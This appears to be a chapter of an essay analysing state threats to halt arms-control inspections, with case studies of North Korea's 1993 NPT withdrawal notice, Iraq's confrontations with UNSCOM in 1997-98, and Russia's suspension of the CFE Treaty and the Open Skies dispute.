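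Washington offered a joint statement, a pledge not to threaten force, and a promise not to strike first with nuclear weapons as long as North Korea stayed in the NPT. It had already made that last promise to every other member. Two American demands were still unsettled on 11 June. North Korea was to remain in the treaty and to "maintain full scope nuclear safeguards", meaning inspections of all its nuclear material. One of Kang's colleagues, Li Yong-ho, suggested that North Korea could "suspend" its withdrawal. Gallucci accepted this in return for a promise to maintain the safeguards.

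The text, reproduced in the peace agreement database PA-X, is less definite than the conversation Quinones remembered. It includes "impartial application of fullscope safeguards" as a principle but gives no date or list of sites. North Korea "decided unilaterally to suspend as long as it considers necessary" its withdrawal, which had not yet taken effect. It therefore kept the right to end the suspension, and nobody wrote down how much notice it would then have to give.

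North Korea also obtained assurances against the threat and use of force, respect for its sovereignty, and further talks with Washington on an equal footing. Quinones does not list Team Spirit among the offers. In a corner of the room after the press conference, Kang told Gallucci that the North Korean military would never accept a special inspection and would use any mention of one to block progress. Gallucci agreed not to use the term in any future statement or agreement, although the demand for a special inspection had set off the crisis and was still the IAEA's official position.

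The United States kept North Korea in the treaty, at least on its own reading, and preserved some of the monitoring. Quinones writes that Washington feared other countries would follow North Korea out. A defection would have been especially awkward before the 1995 decision on extending the NPT. In the earlier notation, *L* was large because of the precedent and *D* was small because most of what the United States gave in return was words, so the deal was worth making even if North Korea was not certain to carry out its threat.

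Contemporaries disagreed about who had won. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Halts Pullout From Nuclear Treaty* (1993) described North Korea as bowing to American pressure. Fisher (1993), in *Clinton Must Press Ahead to End North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, saw "little comfort" in the suspension. President Clinton called it "a first but vital step". All three reactions are defensible, because North Korea had given up its withdrawal date but kept its threat to withdraw.

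### Inspections that only kept the cameras running

The two sides soon disagreed about which inspections North Korea still had to allow. Fischer writes that North Korea had agreed to normal inspection of the seven sites in its initial report. North Korea held that its suspended withdrawal gave it a "unique status" and that the safeguards agreement had been in virtual suspension since 12 June 1993, as the state news agency KCNA (2003) later explained. On this view, it had to allow only the inspections needed for the "continuity of safeguards".

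In practice North Korea's reading prevailed. For the rest of 1993 and into 1994, it limited inspectors to maintaining seals and surveillance, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Blix told the Board in December 1993 that such work no longer gave any meaningful assurance, even about the declared plants.

American diplomats partly went along with the narrower inspections. In February 1994 Gallucci wrote to Kang that he understood the inspections were meant to show that no material had gone missing since the last full inspection. North Korea quoted the letter in a memorandum published by the United Nations (1994) and called it de facto acceptance of its position. The wording suited American priorities. New tapes could help to show whether North Korea was separating more plutonium, but they could not establish what it had done in 1990, which the IAEA had originally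 wanted to know.

The last good chance to find out came in the spring of 1994, when the fuel in the small reactor was due to come out. North Korea said it was the first load, in place since the reactor started up in 1986. If North Korea had secretly replaced an earlier load, it might have reprocessed the old fuel. The IAEA proposed removing the rods in a way that would let it reconstruct the history of the core. In May the North Koreans took them out so hastily and in such disorder that reconstruction became virtually impossible, and no later visit could recover the evidence.

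On 10 June 1994 the IAEA Board suspended the agency's non-medical technical aid to North Korea, and three days later North Korea left the agency. The United States proposed escalating UN sanctions on 16 June, and North Korea repeated a warning that sanctions would mean war. Wit, Poneman and Gallucci, who were in the American government at the time, describe its military planning in *Seven Lessons for Dealing With Today's North Korea Nuclear Crisis*, an excerpt from their book *Going Critical*. Washington was gradually building up its forces on the peninsula, was about to consider larger deployments, and had looked at a pre-emptive strike on Yongbyon. It had not told South Korea about the strike option, though they insist it would have consulted Seoul before using it.

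North Korea had left the agency and destroyed the evidence in the fuel, but it still did not expel the inspectors, who could report any new plutonium production. Wit and his co-authors say a visit by former president Jimmy Carter may have been part of the reason, but so was North Korea's knowledge that expulsion could bring on an American attack. If they are right, what North Korea stood to lose by going ahead, *c*, had risen above anything it stood to gain.

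Carter met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, in mid-June and returned with an offer. North Korea would leave the reactor unfuelled, not reprocess the spent fuel and let the inspectors stay if Washington met its demands for diplomatic recognition, security assurances and nuclear power technology. Kim died soon afterwards, but talks reopened in Geneva in August, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994.

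Under the Framework, North Korea froze its reactors and reprocessing plant, let the IAEA monitor the freeze, and promised to dismantle these facilities eventually. The United States agreed to arrange the construction of two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003. They would cost about $4 billion, of which South Korea was to pay more than half. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. It would stay in the NPT but did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was complete.

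Fischer estimated that this delayed any visit to the two waste sites by at least five years. Gallucci kept his promise to Kang in the wording of the Framework, which required North Korea to take "all steps that may be deemed necessary by the IAEA", a phrase broad enough to cover a special inspection without mentioning one. American critics complained that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something it should never have done. Fischer writes that nobody seemed able to offer a credible alternative, and that most of the critics reluctantly accepted the deal.

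### The unused day returns

The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously for eight years. They could confirm that the plants stood idle, but seventeen rounds of technical talks brought no progress on the key questions about North Korea's initial report, a dispute the Framework had only postponed. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the report, and the reactor builders later scheduled delivery of the first key nuclear components for mid-2005. North Korea had to be in full compliance before the components arrived, so verification should have begun by about mid-2002. North Korea refused even to discuss it, arguing that it owed nothing until the turbines and generators had been delivered.

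In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The consortium building the reactors stopped the oil shipments, starting in December. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it would lift the freeze the next day. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as director general, asked it to leave the seals and cameras alone and meet his experts. North Korea began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. They left on 31 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*.

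On 10 January 2003 the North Korean government declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal from the NPT. Its ambassador to the UN told reporters that the withdrawal would take effect the next day (UN News, 2003). The reasoning, according to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), was that North Korea had given three months' notice in 1993 and suspended it with one day left, so only that day remained when it resumed the withdrawal.

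The 1993 wording helps this argument, because North Korea had suspended its withdrawal without cancelling the notice, and the United States had agreed to a text that let North Korea decide how long the suspension would last. But Article X has no provision for pausing a notice and resuming it years later. In remarks published by the Acronym Institute, ElBaradei said on the day of the announcement that a decision to withdraw could take effect only after three months.

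Bunn and Rhinelander base their objection on the purpose of the notice. When Brazil complained during the NPT negotiations that the draft limited the right to withdraw, the Soviet delegate agreed and justified the limit by citing the Security Council's responsibility for peace. On this view, the three months' notice is meant to give the Council time to examine the reasons for withdrawal and act if necessary. North Korea's 2003 announcement gave it one day.

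North Korea's stated reasons for withdrawing create a further difficulty for it. In 1993 it cited a military exercise and a request for a special inspection. Bunn and Rhinelander write that North Korea apparently felt no need to give reasons in 2003, but the North Korean government's *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea on Withdraw* (2003) lists several, including the lost oil, President George W. Bush's "axis of evil" speech and the fear of a pre-emptive nuclear attack. These reasons had arisen since 1993, so if they were the "extraordinary events" that Article X requires, they arguably called for a new notice. If the 1993 notice was still running, North Korea was withdrawing on grounds that were ten years old.

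A valid withdrawal would also have ended the safeguards agreement. A government that insisted only on three full months' notice had no remaining objection by April 2003. Japan, however, maintained that North Korea was still bound because it had not followed the proper procedure, according to VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003). Neither the treaty's members nor the Security Council issued an agreed ruling on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the IAEA said it had no standing to give one. The Council expressed "concern" in April, after China, which preferred talks, had again resisted stronger action.

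The compromise of June 1993 therefore created a problem that took almost a decade to appear. A threat usually becomes less believable when the party making it postpones its own deadline, but this postponement let North Korea claim that it could leave the treaty with a day's warning. The Americans could have asked it to cancel its notice of withdrawal, or to agree that any future withdrawal would require a new three-month notice period. North Korea might have refused, since the withdrawal was only hours from taking effect.

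### Bargaining, concealment or both

North Korea was certainly bargaining. It named its demands, sent a skilled negotiator and settled on the last day. An analyst who visited in May 1993 judged in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* that North Korea's leaders had not yet decided between a full arsenal and a small residual option that they could trade for better relations. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003) recorded that even in January 2003 North Korea said it might reverse its withdrawal if oil deliveries resumed.

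Still, the withdrawal notice itself gained North Korea little. The American promise of reactors and oil came nineteen months later, after the reactor unloading and the war scare. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* dates serious American negotiation only from June 1994. By then North Korea had spent fuel that it could turn into several bombs, and two larger reactors under construction. According to Fischer, Washington was bargaining for an end to plutonium separation, which would have worried it even under full inspection. The NPT threat helped bring the Americans into negotiations, but it does not deserve credit for the whole Agreed Framework.

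The evidence for concealment is also strong. The discrepancies came to light eight months before the notice, and North Korea gave the notice a day before the inspection team was due to leave Vienna. At the end of March it offered to discuss the safeguards agreement with the IAEA but refused to discuss special inspections. A year later it removed the fuel, which destroyed evidence on the same question. North Korea said that the United States, with which it was technically still at war, was using the IAEA to spy on military bases. This fear was reasonable, since the request for special inspections did rest partly on American intelligence, but it does not explain why North Korea mixed up the fuel rods.

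The two explanations are compatible. North Korea repeatedly accepted monitoring of its declared plants, and even a freeze on their operation, in exchange for assurances, oil and the promise of reactors, but it never offered access to the two waste sites in return for anything. A government with a small amount of undeclared plutonium and a large plutonium programme still ahead of it would have good reason to behave this way. The amount of undeclared plutonium remains unknown because the IAEA never managed to verify the initial report. The nuclear test of October 2006 does not settle the matter, since North Korea had by then gone almost four years without inspectors and could have reprocessed the fuel it unloaded in 1994.

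Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2017) show that, before the notice, George H. W. Bush's administration already thought North Korea might be negotiating in bad faith but still considered talks the best course. Even the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, rejected military force. According to Wit and his colleagues, the Clinton administration gave top priority to keeping North Korea from getting more separated plutonium, and it resisted internal pressure to add demands that might wreck a deal. It could therefore bargain with a government it suspected of hiding something, as long as the hidden amount was small and monitoring covered future activity.

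## Iraq, 1997 and 1998: threats that were read as proof of hidden weapons

Most of the dispute in Iraq was about weapons from before 1991, whereas the United States could bargain with North Korea without settling what had happened at Yongbyon before 1992. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, and in April of that year the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range above 150 km. The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. UNSCOM had to supervise the destruction of the weapons and establish how many there had been.

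CBS News' *U.N. Whacks Iraq* explained that trade sanctions, in force since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, would stay until UN arms experts certified that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. The Security Council reviewed the sanctions periodically, and the United States could veto any decision to lift them. The certification requirement made it awkward for Iraq to threaten to stop inspections, because UNSCOM could certify nothing without access. If Iraq carried out the threat, it would lose the only agreed way to get the sanctions lifted, which was what it was demanding.

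Iraq had made this threat before. In June 1995 its vice president, Taha Yassin Ramadan, said that Iraq would stop cooperating with UNSCOM unless the inspectors' report of 19 June helped to end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein repeated the threat in July. On 9 August his son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then withdrew the threat and admitted that its biological weapons programme had been larger than it had claimed. This account comes from the Duelfer report, the final report, issued in 2004, of the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion. Iraq had therefore been deceiving the inspectors when it threatened to shut them out in 1995, and diplomats remembered this when the threats resumed.

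### Two rounds that ended with the inspectors back

On 29 October 1997 the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, wrote to the Council that Iraq would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM. They had to leave by a deadline, reportedly a week later. He also wanted UNSCOM to stop using an American U-2 spy plane. Six days earlier, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, the Council had extended a suspension of its sanctions reviews and warned of further sanctions. Iraq may also have expected a weak response. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that the Council had been meeting Iraqi challenges with "diminishing vigor" since the Gulf War.

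The Council called the order unacceptable the same day, and on 12 November it imposed a travel ban on the Iraqi officials responsible for obstruction. Iraq expelled the Americans a day later. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, then withdrew most of his other staff. By mid-November, American military action seemed to be looming, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Collapse of Iraq-UNSCOM Relations* (1997). On 20 November, Russia brokered an agreement that let the whole team return, including the Americans, and inspections resumed two days later.

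In December Iraq told Butler that his inspectors could not enter "presidential and sovereign" sites, a category new to UNSCOM. In January it blocked a team led by an American, Scott Ritter, whom it called a spy. The same month, it reportedly announced that the sanctions had to end within six months.

The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, flew to Baghdad on 20 February 1998 and signed a memorandum with Aziz three days later. Iraq promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted" access. In return it got special procedures for visits to eight presidential sites and a promise that UNSCOM would respect its security, sovereignty and dignity. Annan said the agreement contained "no time limits or deadlines", according to Deseret News' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998). On the day he arrived, the Council more than doubled the amount of oil Iraq could sell to pay for food and medicine.

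The British prime minister, Tony Blair, told parliament that "nothing else" apart from diplomacy and a "firm willingness to use force" would have changed Saddam's mind, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public inquiry into the 2003 war. Blair may have been right, but Saddam also gained something by signing. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the Council decided a month later to review the sanctions every sixty days, and Iraq began to hope that they would soon end. Inspectors had entered all eight sites by 4 April, and in May Butler told the Council that access was good enough to end the travel ban.

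### The August halt and an offer from the Council

The improvement lasted until the summer. In June it became known that laboratories had found traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of Iraqi missile warheads, although Iraq insisted it had never put VX into a weapon. In July inspectors at Air Force headquarters found a document listing the chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and Iraqi officials snatched it from the chief inspector's hands.

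Early in August Aziz demanded that Butler report to the Council that Iraq had disarmed. Butler refused. The Acronym Institute recorded him saying afterwards, "I can't do disarmament by declaration." Annan later wrote, in a passage quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, that Iraq had "clearly taken a strategic decision to force the issue". He added that Butler was already weakened by allegations, some from inside UNSCOM, that intelligence agencies had used the mission for their own purposes.

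On 5 August Iraq stopped all disarmament work and confined monitoring to sites already on UNSCOM's list. It would not resume cooperation until the Council lifted the oil embargo, according to EBSCO's *Iraq Disarmament Crisis Climaxes in Air Strikes*. This was a suspension with a demand rather than a deadline threat, since Iraq acted first and set no date.

The Council replied on 9 September with Resolution 1194. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Iraq's Decision to Suspend Cooperation with UNSCOM, IAEA* (1998) gives the text, which calls the halt a "totally unacceptable contravention" of Iraq's obligations. The Council cancelled the October sanctions review and said it would hold no more until Iraq reversed its decision and the inspectors could do their full work again. But it offered a comprehensive review of everything Iraq had done since 1991, once cooperation resumed.

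All fifteen members voted in favour, for different reasons. CBS News reported that France, Russia and China had planned to push for easing sanctions in October, and the comprehensive review was their compensation for losing that chance. The review might have forced the Council to acknowledge how much Iraq had already given up. Iraq's own ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, predicted that it would lead to the end of sanctions. The August halt therefore won Iraq the offer of a review, but only if it let the inspectors back in. On 30 October the members agreed on a letter setting out how they thought the review should work.

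### 31 October and Resolution 1205

The next day Iraq stopped all of UNSCOM's remaining work, including monitoring. It did not tell the inspectors to leave, it left the cameras running, and it let the IAEA continue as long as the agency worked separately from UNSCOM. Iraq could easily have reversed these concessions, but they did little to lessen the effect of the halt. Butler had told the Council in August that he could no longer give it the same level of assurance about Iraq's weapons, and he now reported that he could not give it "any level of assurance".

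On 5 November the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1205, which condemned the decision as a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687. Members interpreted the decision differently, according to the United Nations (1998) summary of their speeches. Costa Rica thought Iraq was haggling for more concessions. Sweden agreed that Iraq was trying to bargain and said the Council could not bargain over its own resolutions. Slovenia found Iraq's motives hard to understand, and Gabon's ambassador warned that its attitude "could only heighten suspicions". China also wanted Iraq to reverse its decisions, but partly blamed the Council for failing to give Iraq a fair assessment. One French complaint, in the Acronym Institute's record of the crisis, was that Iraq had "inexplicably" broken off just as the Council was moving toward the French position.

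After earlier obstruction, UNSCOM had written in a report quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* that inspectors with full access were "highly likely" to find banned items, and that Iraq's efforts to block them tended to "affirm this view". On this reasoning, every refusal counted as evidence of weapons, and a search that found nothing did little to rule them out because Iraq might have moved them first.

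The members also disagreed about what they had just authorised, so Iraq could infer very little from their unanimous vote about whether anyone would bomb it. Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, argued that a serious breach of Resolution 687 might revive the permission to use force that the Council had given earlier. The American ambassador considered the words "flagrant violation" in the text significant and said the United States had the authority to act. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said that the resolution did not imply the use of force, and Kenya saw nothing in it that allowed action without a further Council decision.

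### The retreat and the bombing

Iraq backed down on 14 November, when American strike aircraft were reportedly already in the air. It withdrew its August and October decisions and promised full cooperation. The Council accepted this, but said Iraq would have to earn its confidence through "unconditional and sustained" cooperation before the comprehensive review could begin.

The inspectors resumed work on 17 November and reported four weeks later. Their reports appear in *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998). The IAEA had made 28 inspections at known sites and 11 at new ones, and found that Iraq had given it "the necessary level of cooperation". Butler reported that most monitoring inspections had gone smoothly too. But Iraq had answered only one of his requests for twelve sets of documents on chemical weapons and missiles, and it still refused to return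 the Air Force document. It had delayed inspectors at a party headquarters until they gave up, and had emptied another building before they arrived. Butler concluded that he could not do the disarmament work the Council had assigned him.

Annan suggested three options to the Council. It could decide that there was no basis yet for a comprehensive review, give Iraq more time, or hold the review anyway. The members were still discussing them on 16 December when the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes, Operation Desert Fox. Butler had already withdrawn his staff.

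The Council met that night during the bombing. Hamdoon complained that Butler had picked out five incidents from 300, according to the United Nations' *Iraq Contends International Law Flouted; United States, United Kingdom Say Diplomacy Exhausted* (1998). Russia and China called the attack unprovoked and accused Butler of distorting or evading the facts. Japan supported the attack. Portugal and Slovenia regretted it but mainly blamed Iraq. Sweden also blamed Iraq, but objected that the Council had not finished its own assessment. Portugal was not surprised by the attack, because the United States and Britain had said in November that they would act without returning to the Council if Iraq failed to cooperate.

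On 19 December Ramadan said that the "commission of spies" was finished in Iraq. The accusation had some substance, since the United States admitted in January 1999 that UN inspectors had installed equipment used to spy on Saddam, according to ABC 17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*. UNSCOM never returned, and Iraq did not agree to admit its successor until September 2002.

Without inspectors, the governments that had ordered the bombing could not tell what it had achieved. A British defence official told the Iraq Inquiry that the ministry could not assure anyone that air power alone had dealt with the weapons. Condoleezza Rice, the American national security adviser in 2003, wrote that the strikes had done more damage than anyone knew at the time. The strikes on Iran in 2025 left similar uncertainty.

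### What Iraq was hiding

Helfont (2023) recalls in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that soon after the 2003 invasion it became clear Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Survey Group traced the problem to July 1991, when Saddam ordered the secret destruction of large numbers of undeclared weapons. He wanted to hide how much Iraq had possessed, so his officials kept no adequate record of what they destroyed. One of his advisers later ranked the decision with the invasion of Kuwait for the harm it did to Iraq. By 1998 the government was trying to prove that it no longer had weapons it had never admitted having, but it could not document their destruction.

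According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), Iraq then had to choose between revealing more about its old programmes, which made the Council less likely to lift the sanctions, and continuing to deny them, which also kept the sanctions in place. After Husayn Kamil defected in 1995, Iraq handed over a large cache of hidden documents. These confirmed that it had been deceiving the inspectors, and UNSCOM responded with more aggressive searches, which taught the leadership to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny.

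Braut-Hegghammer adds that principal-agent problems made the dilemma worse, because leaders could not rely on subordinates to carry out orders or report honestly. In one example from the Iraq Survey Group's interviews, the minister for military industry made his employees certify in 1997, on pain of death, that they held no documents about banned weapons, and his scientists then turned in rooms full of them. A government that did not know what documents its own employees held could hardly have given Butler a complete account, even if it had wanted to.

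Iraq had reasons to obstruct inspections that had nothing to do with existing weapons. It refused to give up the Air Force document because it feared Iran would use it to claim compensation for chemical attacks, and it imprisoned the brigadier who had failed to hide it in time. Saddam's security service had orders to keep his instructions, war plans and family papers away from inspectors, and the palaces mattered to his personal safety. The Survey Group judged that the breakdowns of 1998 probably would have happened whether or not Iraq still had weapons. If so, they were almost no evidence that it did. In the earlier Bayes example, by contrast, hiders made threats four times as often as innocent governments.

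But Iraq was hiding records and past use, and after the Air Force incident Saddam set up a committee to purge the files of the military industries. Several of his officials told the Survey Group that he meant to resume the programmes once the sanctions ended. They were in custody and had reason to blame him, although he also hinted at this in his own interview. The inspectors were right that Iraq was concealing something important, but wrong to assume that it must be weapons. That assumption was reasonable after 1995, but further obstruction could not confirm it.

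### Whether the retreats made the threats weaker

By mid-November 1998 Iraq had cut off cooperation four times in about a year and reversed itself each time:

| What Iraq cut | Reversed after | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| American inspectors, 13 November 1997 | 7 days | Nothing it had demanded |
| Ritter's team, 13 January 1998, with presidential sites also closed | 41 days | Special procedures at eight sites and larger oil sales |
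| Disarmament work, 5 August 1998 | 101 days | The offer of a comprehensive review |
| All UNSCOM activity, 31 October 1998 | 14 days | No air strikes that month |

Iraq had repeatedly shut inspectors out, so the United States had no reason to doubt that it would do so again. Retreating did Saddam little harm at home, but each reversal made his next promise of cooperation less believable. A White House timeline later described a "repeated pattern" in which Iraq accepted inspections without conditions and then demanded conditions. Greenstock made the same complaint on the night of the bombing and recalled a November warning that there would be no second chance. The retreats also suggested that Iraq gave way when it faced bombers, which strengthened the case for sending them.

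Still, the retreats probably don't explain why Iraq failed to get what it wanted. Iraq mainly wanted sanctions to end, and Washington showed little interest in ending them however much Iraq cooperated. Washington had even opposed asking Annan to report on Iraq's disarmament. The Iraq Inquiry begins its account of the American policy of regime change with a Washington think tank's open letter of January 1998, months before the August halt. In the earlier notation, *D* was too high for any threat to work. Meanwhile *L* was shrinking, because inspectors who could visit a factory but not obtain its records were worth less to the United States, which by December was prepared to lose them.

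Some observers explained the strikes by American domestic politics instead. An editor's note to a German translation of Butler's report points out that they began just before the House of Representatives met to consider impeaching President Clinton. That might help to explain the choice of day, but it cannot explain the decision to use force, because the United States had been ready to bomb Iraq in November, a month earlier, and most likely would have done so if Iraq had not backed down.

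Iraq gained more from losing the inspectors than from threatening to expel them. Aziz later told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that the choice had been between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them. The former head wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that no one should have been surprised that Iraq chose sanctions without inspectors. *Unity on Iraq Hard to Find* (Haq, 1998) reported that after the bombing the Council could not agree on what to do next. In October 1999 the Council raised the limit on Iraq's oil exports, and two months later it abolished the limit, although no UNSCOM inspector had entered the country since the strikes. So for a while *c* was lower than either side had expected.

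Saddam concluded that Western military pressure would get no worse than Desert Fox, and he overestimated how far Russia, France and China would protect him. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 he was slow to see that the danger had grown. The head of the Survey Group thinks it highly likely that the momentum for an invasion would have faded if Saddam had freely accepted inspectors in 2002.

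## Russia, the United States and European treaties: dates that passed without a concession

Iraq risked air strikes whenever it shut inspectors out, but Russia did not when it threatened in 2007 to stop inspections under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). Russia did stand to lose its own inspection rights, because every member of the treaty both sent and received inspectors. In this dispute and the later ones between Russia and the West, neither side expected a war over monitoring, and Russia and the United States could still watch each other by satellite if inspections ended.

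NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in 1990. It capped the tanks, armoured combat vehicles, heavy artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each bloc could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Separate limits applied to the northern and southern edges of this area, known as the flanks. At the end of each year, members exchanged figures on their weapons, which helped determine how many inspections each had to accept the following year. Russia hosted about fifty a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*. A member could refuse an inspection of a declared site only if it would have put too many teams on its territory at once.

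### Five demands and 150 days

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and several of its former members later joined NATO. In 1999 the treaty's members signed an adapted version in Istanbul that replaced the limits on blocs with a ceiling for each country, but it could not take effect until all thirty had ratified it. By late 2007 only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine had done so. NATO governments were waiting for Russia to withdraw its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised in Istanbul. Russia said the two matters were unrelated. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had by then joined NATO but could not join the original treaty, which had no provision for new members, so it did not limit their weapons.

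According to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, President Vladimir Putin proposed in his annual address on 26 April 2007 that Russia consider ending its treaty obligations if talks with NATO made no progress. He signed a decree on 13 July, and the next day Russia notified the treaty's other members that it would stop sending data and hosting inspections in 150 days. Loshchinin (2007), in *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative*, passed on the foreign ministry's assurance that Russia was not "shutting the door to further dialogue".

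The CFE Treaty lets a member withdraw on 150 days' notice but has no clause on suspension. The American Society of International Law's *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* suggests that Russia was probably still relying on the treaty's text, since it gave the notice required for withdrawal. Suspending suited Russia better than leaving because it kept its seat on the treaty's consultative body and its president could reverse the decision himself.

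American and Russian officials met repeatedly that autumn. *Twenty-First Century Security in the OSCE Region* (Kramer, 2007), a State Department official's testimony to a congressional commission, describes an American offer of parallel steps. If Russia committed itself to finishing its withdrawals, some allies would start ratifying the adapted treaty while the troops were still leaving. NATO had previously insisted that the troops leave first, so the threat had shifted NATO's position a little. The Jamestown Foundation's *“Action for Action” on the CFE Treaty* describes a version of the plan in which Russia would settle the future of its last base in Georgia by 31 December and of its troops in Moldova by 15 February 2008, and the treaty would be in force by the summer.

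NATO later published the terms. The table compares them with the five demands that the Russian Foreign Ministry (2007) listed on the day of the suspension.

| What Russia demanded | What the package offered |
|---|---|
| The adapted treaty in force soon, without "artificial conditions" | Ratification in step with agreed Russian moves in Georgia and Moldova |
| An end to flank limits on Russian territory | A review after the treaty took effect, at which Russia could raise the subject |
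| Compensation for the forces NATO had gained by expanding | Possible changes to weapons ceilings, in the same review |
| The Baltic states and Slovenia inside the treaty | A public promise by all four to apply once the adapted treaty was in force |
| Restraint in stationing troops abroad | An agreed definition of the "substantial combat forces" mentioned in a NATO-Russia accord |

NATO wrote that the package addressed all of Russia's concerns, but the package offered only to discuss the flank limits later. Kramer told the commission that Washington had "held firmly" on the limits. Russia had already ratified the adapted treaty, which kept the flank limits in a modified form, so it was now asking for more than that treaty gave it.

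Kramer found a meeting in Berlin in late October encouraging. European officials interviewed in November for the Arms Control Association's *Europe Eager to Preserve CFE Treaty* were gloomier, and most expected Russia to carry out the threat. Western officials complained that they kept making proposals while Russia repeated its grievances and added new demands. One saw "no sign that the Russians were seeking solutions to avoid a suspension". Yet Russia was meeting part of NATO's condition while its parliament approved the suspension. In mid-November, Russia finished withdrawing from the second of two Georgian bases it had promised in 2005 to vacate.

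### NATO goes on complying

Russia suspended the treaty at midnight Moscow time on 12 December 2007 and skipped that week's data exchange. It kept attending the consultative body and said it had no plans for a "massive buildup". It also voluntarily gave members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) a separate, less precise report on its forces.

NATO criticised the suspension but did not retaliate, and its members kept sending Russia their data. The European officials had explained in November that they wanted to make it easy for Russia to come back and to show the other seven members outside NATO that they still had to comply. The policy was sensible, but Russia lost almost nothing at first because it could read NATO's figures without supplying its own.

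NATO members also kept asking to inspect Russian forces. By the end of November 2010 Russia had turned down 90 requests, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011). The department judged that none of the treaty's compliance problems was militarily significant for the United States or for NATO as a whole. It worried more about the political damage and warned that governments might decide they could disregard arms control agreements at will.

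The department's report gives an example of what outsiders could still learn. In 2008, the year of Russia's war with Georgia, the Russian press reported that most of the heavy equipment of two Russian units had moved into Georgia's breakaway regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Figures that Russia supplied under a separate exchange showed a considerable amount of equipment there in January 2010. American officials were almost certain that it came from those units, but nobody could go and count the vehicles.

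The war also wrecked the compromise. Only about 200 Russian soldiers remained in Georgia in late 2007, but in August 2008 Russia sent in many more and then recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. Every other member of the treaty regarded the two regions as Georgian territory, where the adapted treaty allows foreign troops only with Georgia's consent. The Obama administration tried to negotiate a new framework in 2010, but the talks stalled by mid-2011. Russia would accept neither the principle of host consent nor a return to the original treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*.

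On 22 November 2011, almost four years after the suspension, the United States announced that it would stop giving Russia data and admitting Russian inspectors. Allies including Britain and Turkey did the same that day. The Russian Foreign Ministry saw "nothing dramatic" in this (*Russian MFA Press and Information Department Comment*, 2011). It listed three other sources of information on European armies, including the Open Skies Treaty, and considered them sufficient.

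The CFE Treaty formally remained in force for another twelve years. Russia withdrew on 7 November 2023, in the second year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which left the treaty's limits binding only on the remaining members. The United States suspended all its obligations to those members from 7 December, in coordination with its allies. Sullivan (2023), in *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States' Suspension*, argued that this would strengthen NATO by removing restrictions on its planning, deployments and exercises.

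### Open Skies: two governments leave in turn

The Open Skies Treaty gave its 34 members the right to photograph one another's entire territory from the air. Davis counts more than 1,500 flights from 2002 to 2020 in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. The United States had a quota of 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together. A host could restrict a flight only for weather or safety, and no military base was exempt.

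The United States had two main complaints. Since 2014 Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily militarised territory between Poland and Lithuania, to a total of 500 km. Since 2010 it had closed a strip along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia to flights. The treaty forbids flights within 10 km of a border with a non-member, and Russia maintained that the two regions were independent countries outside the treaty.

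On 21 May 2020 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty in six months but might reconsider if Russia returned to "full compliance". Reif and Bugos (2020), in *U.S. to Withdraw From Open Skies Treaty*, report that members of both parties in Congress opposed the notice. European allies shared some of the complaints about Russia but regretted the decision, and twelve governments promised to go on implementing the treaty.

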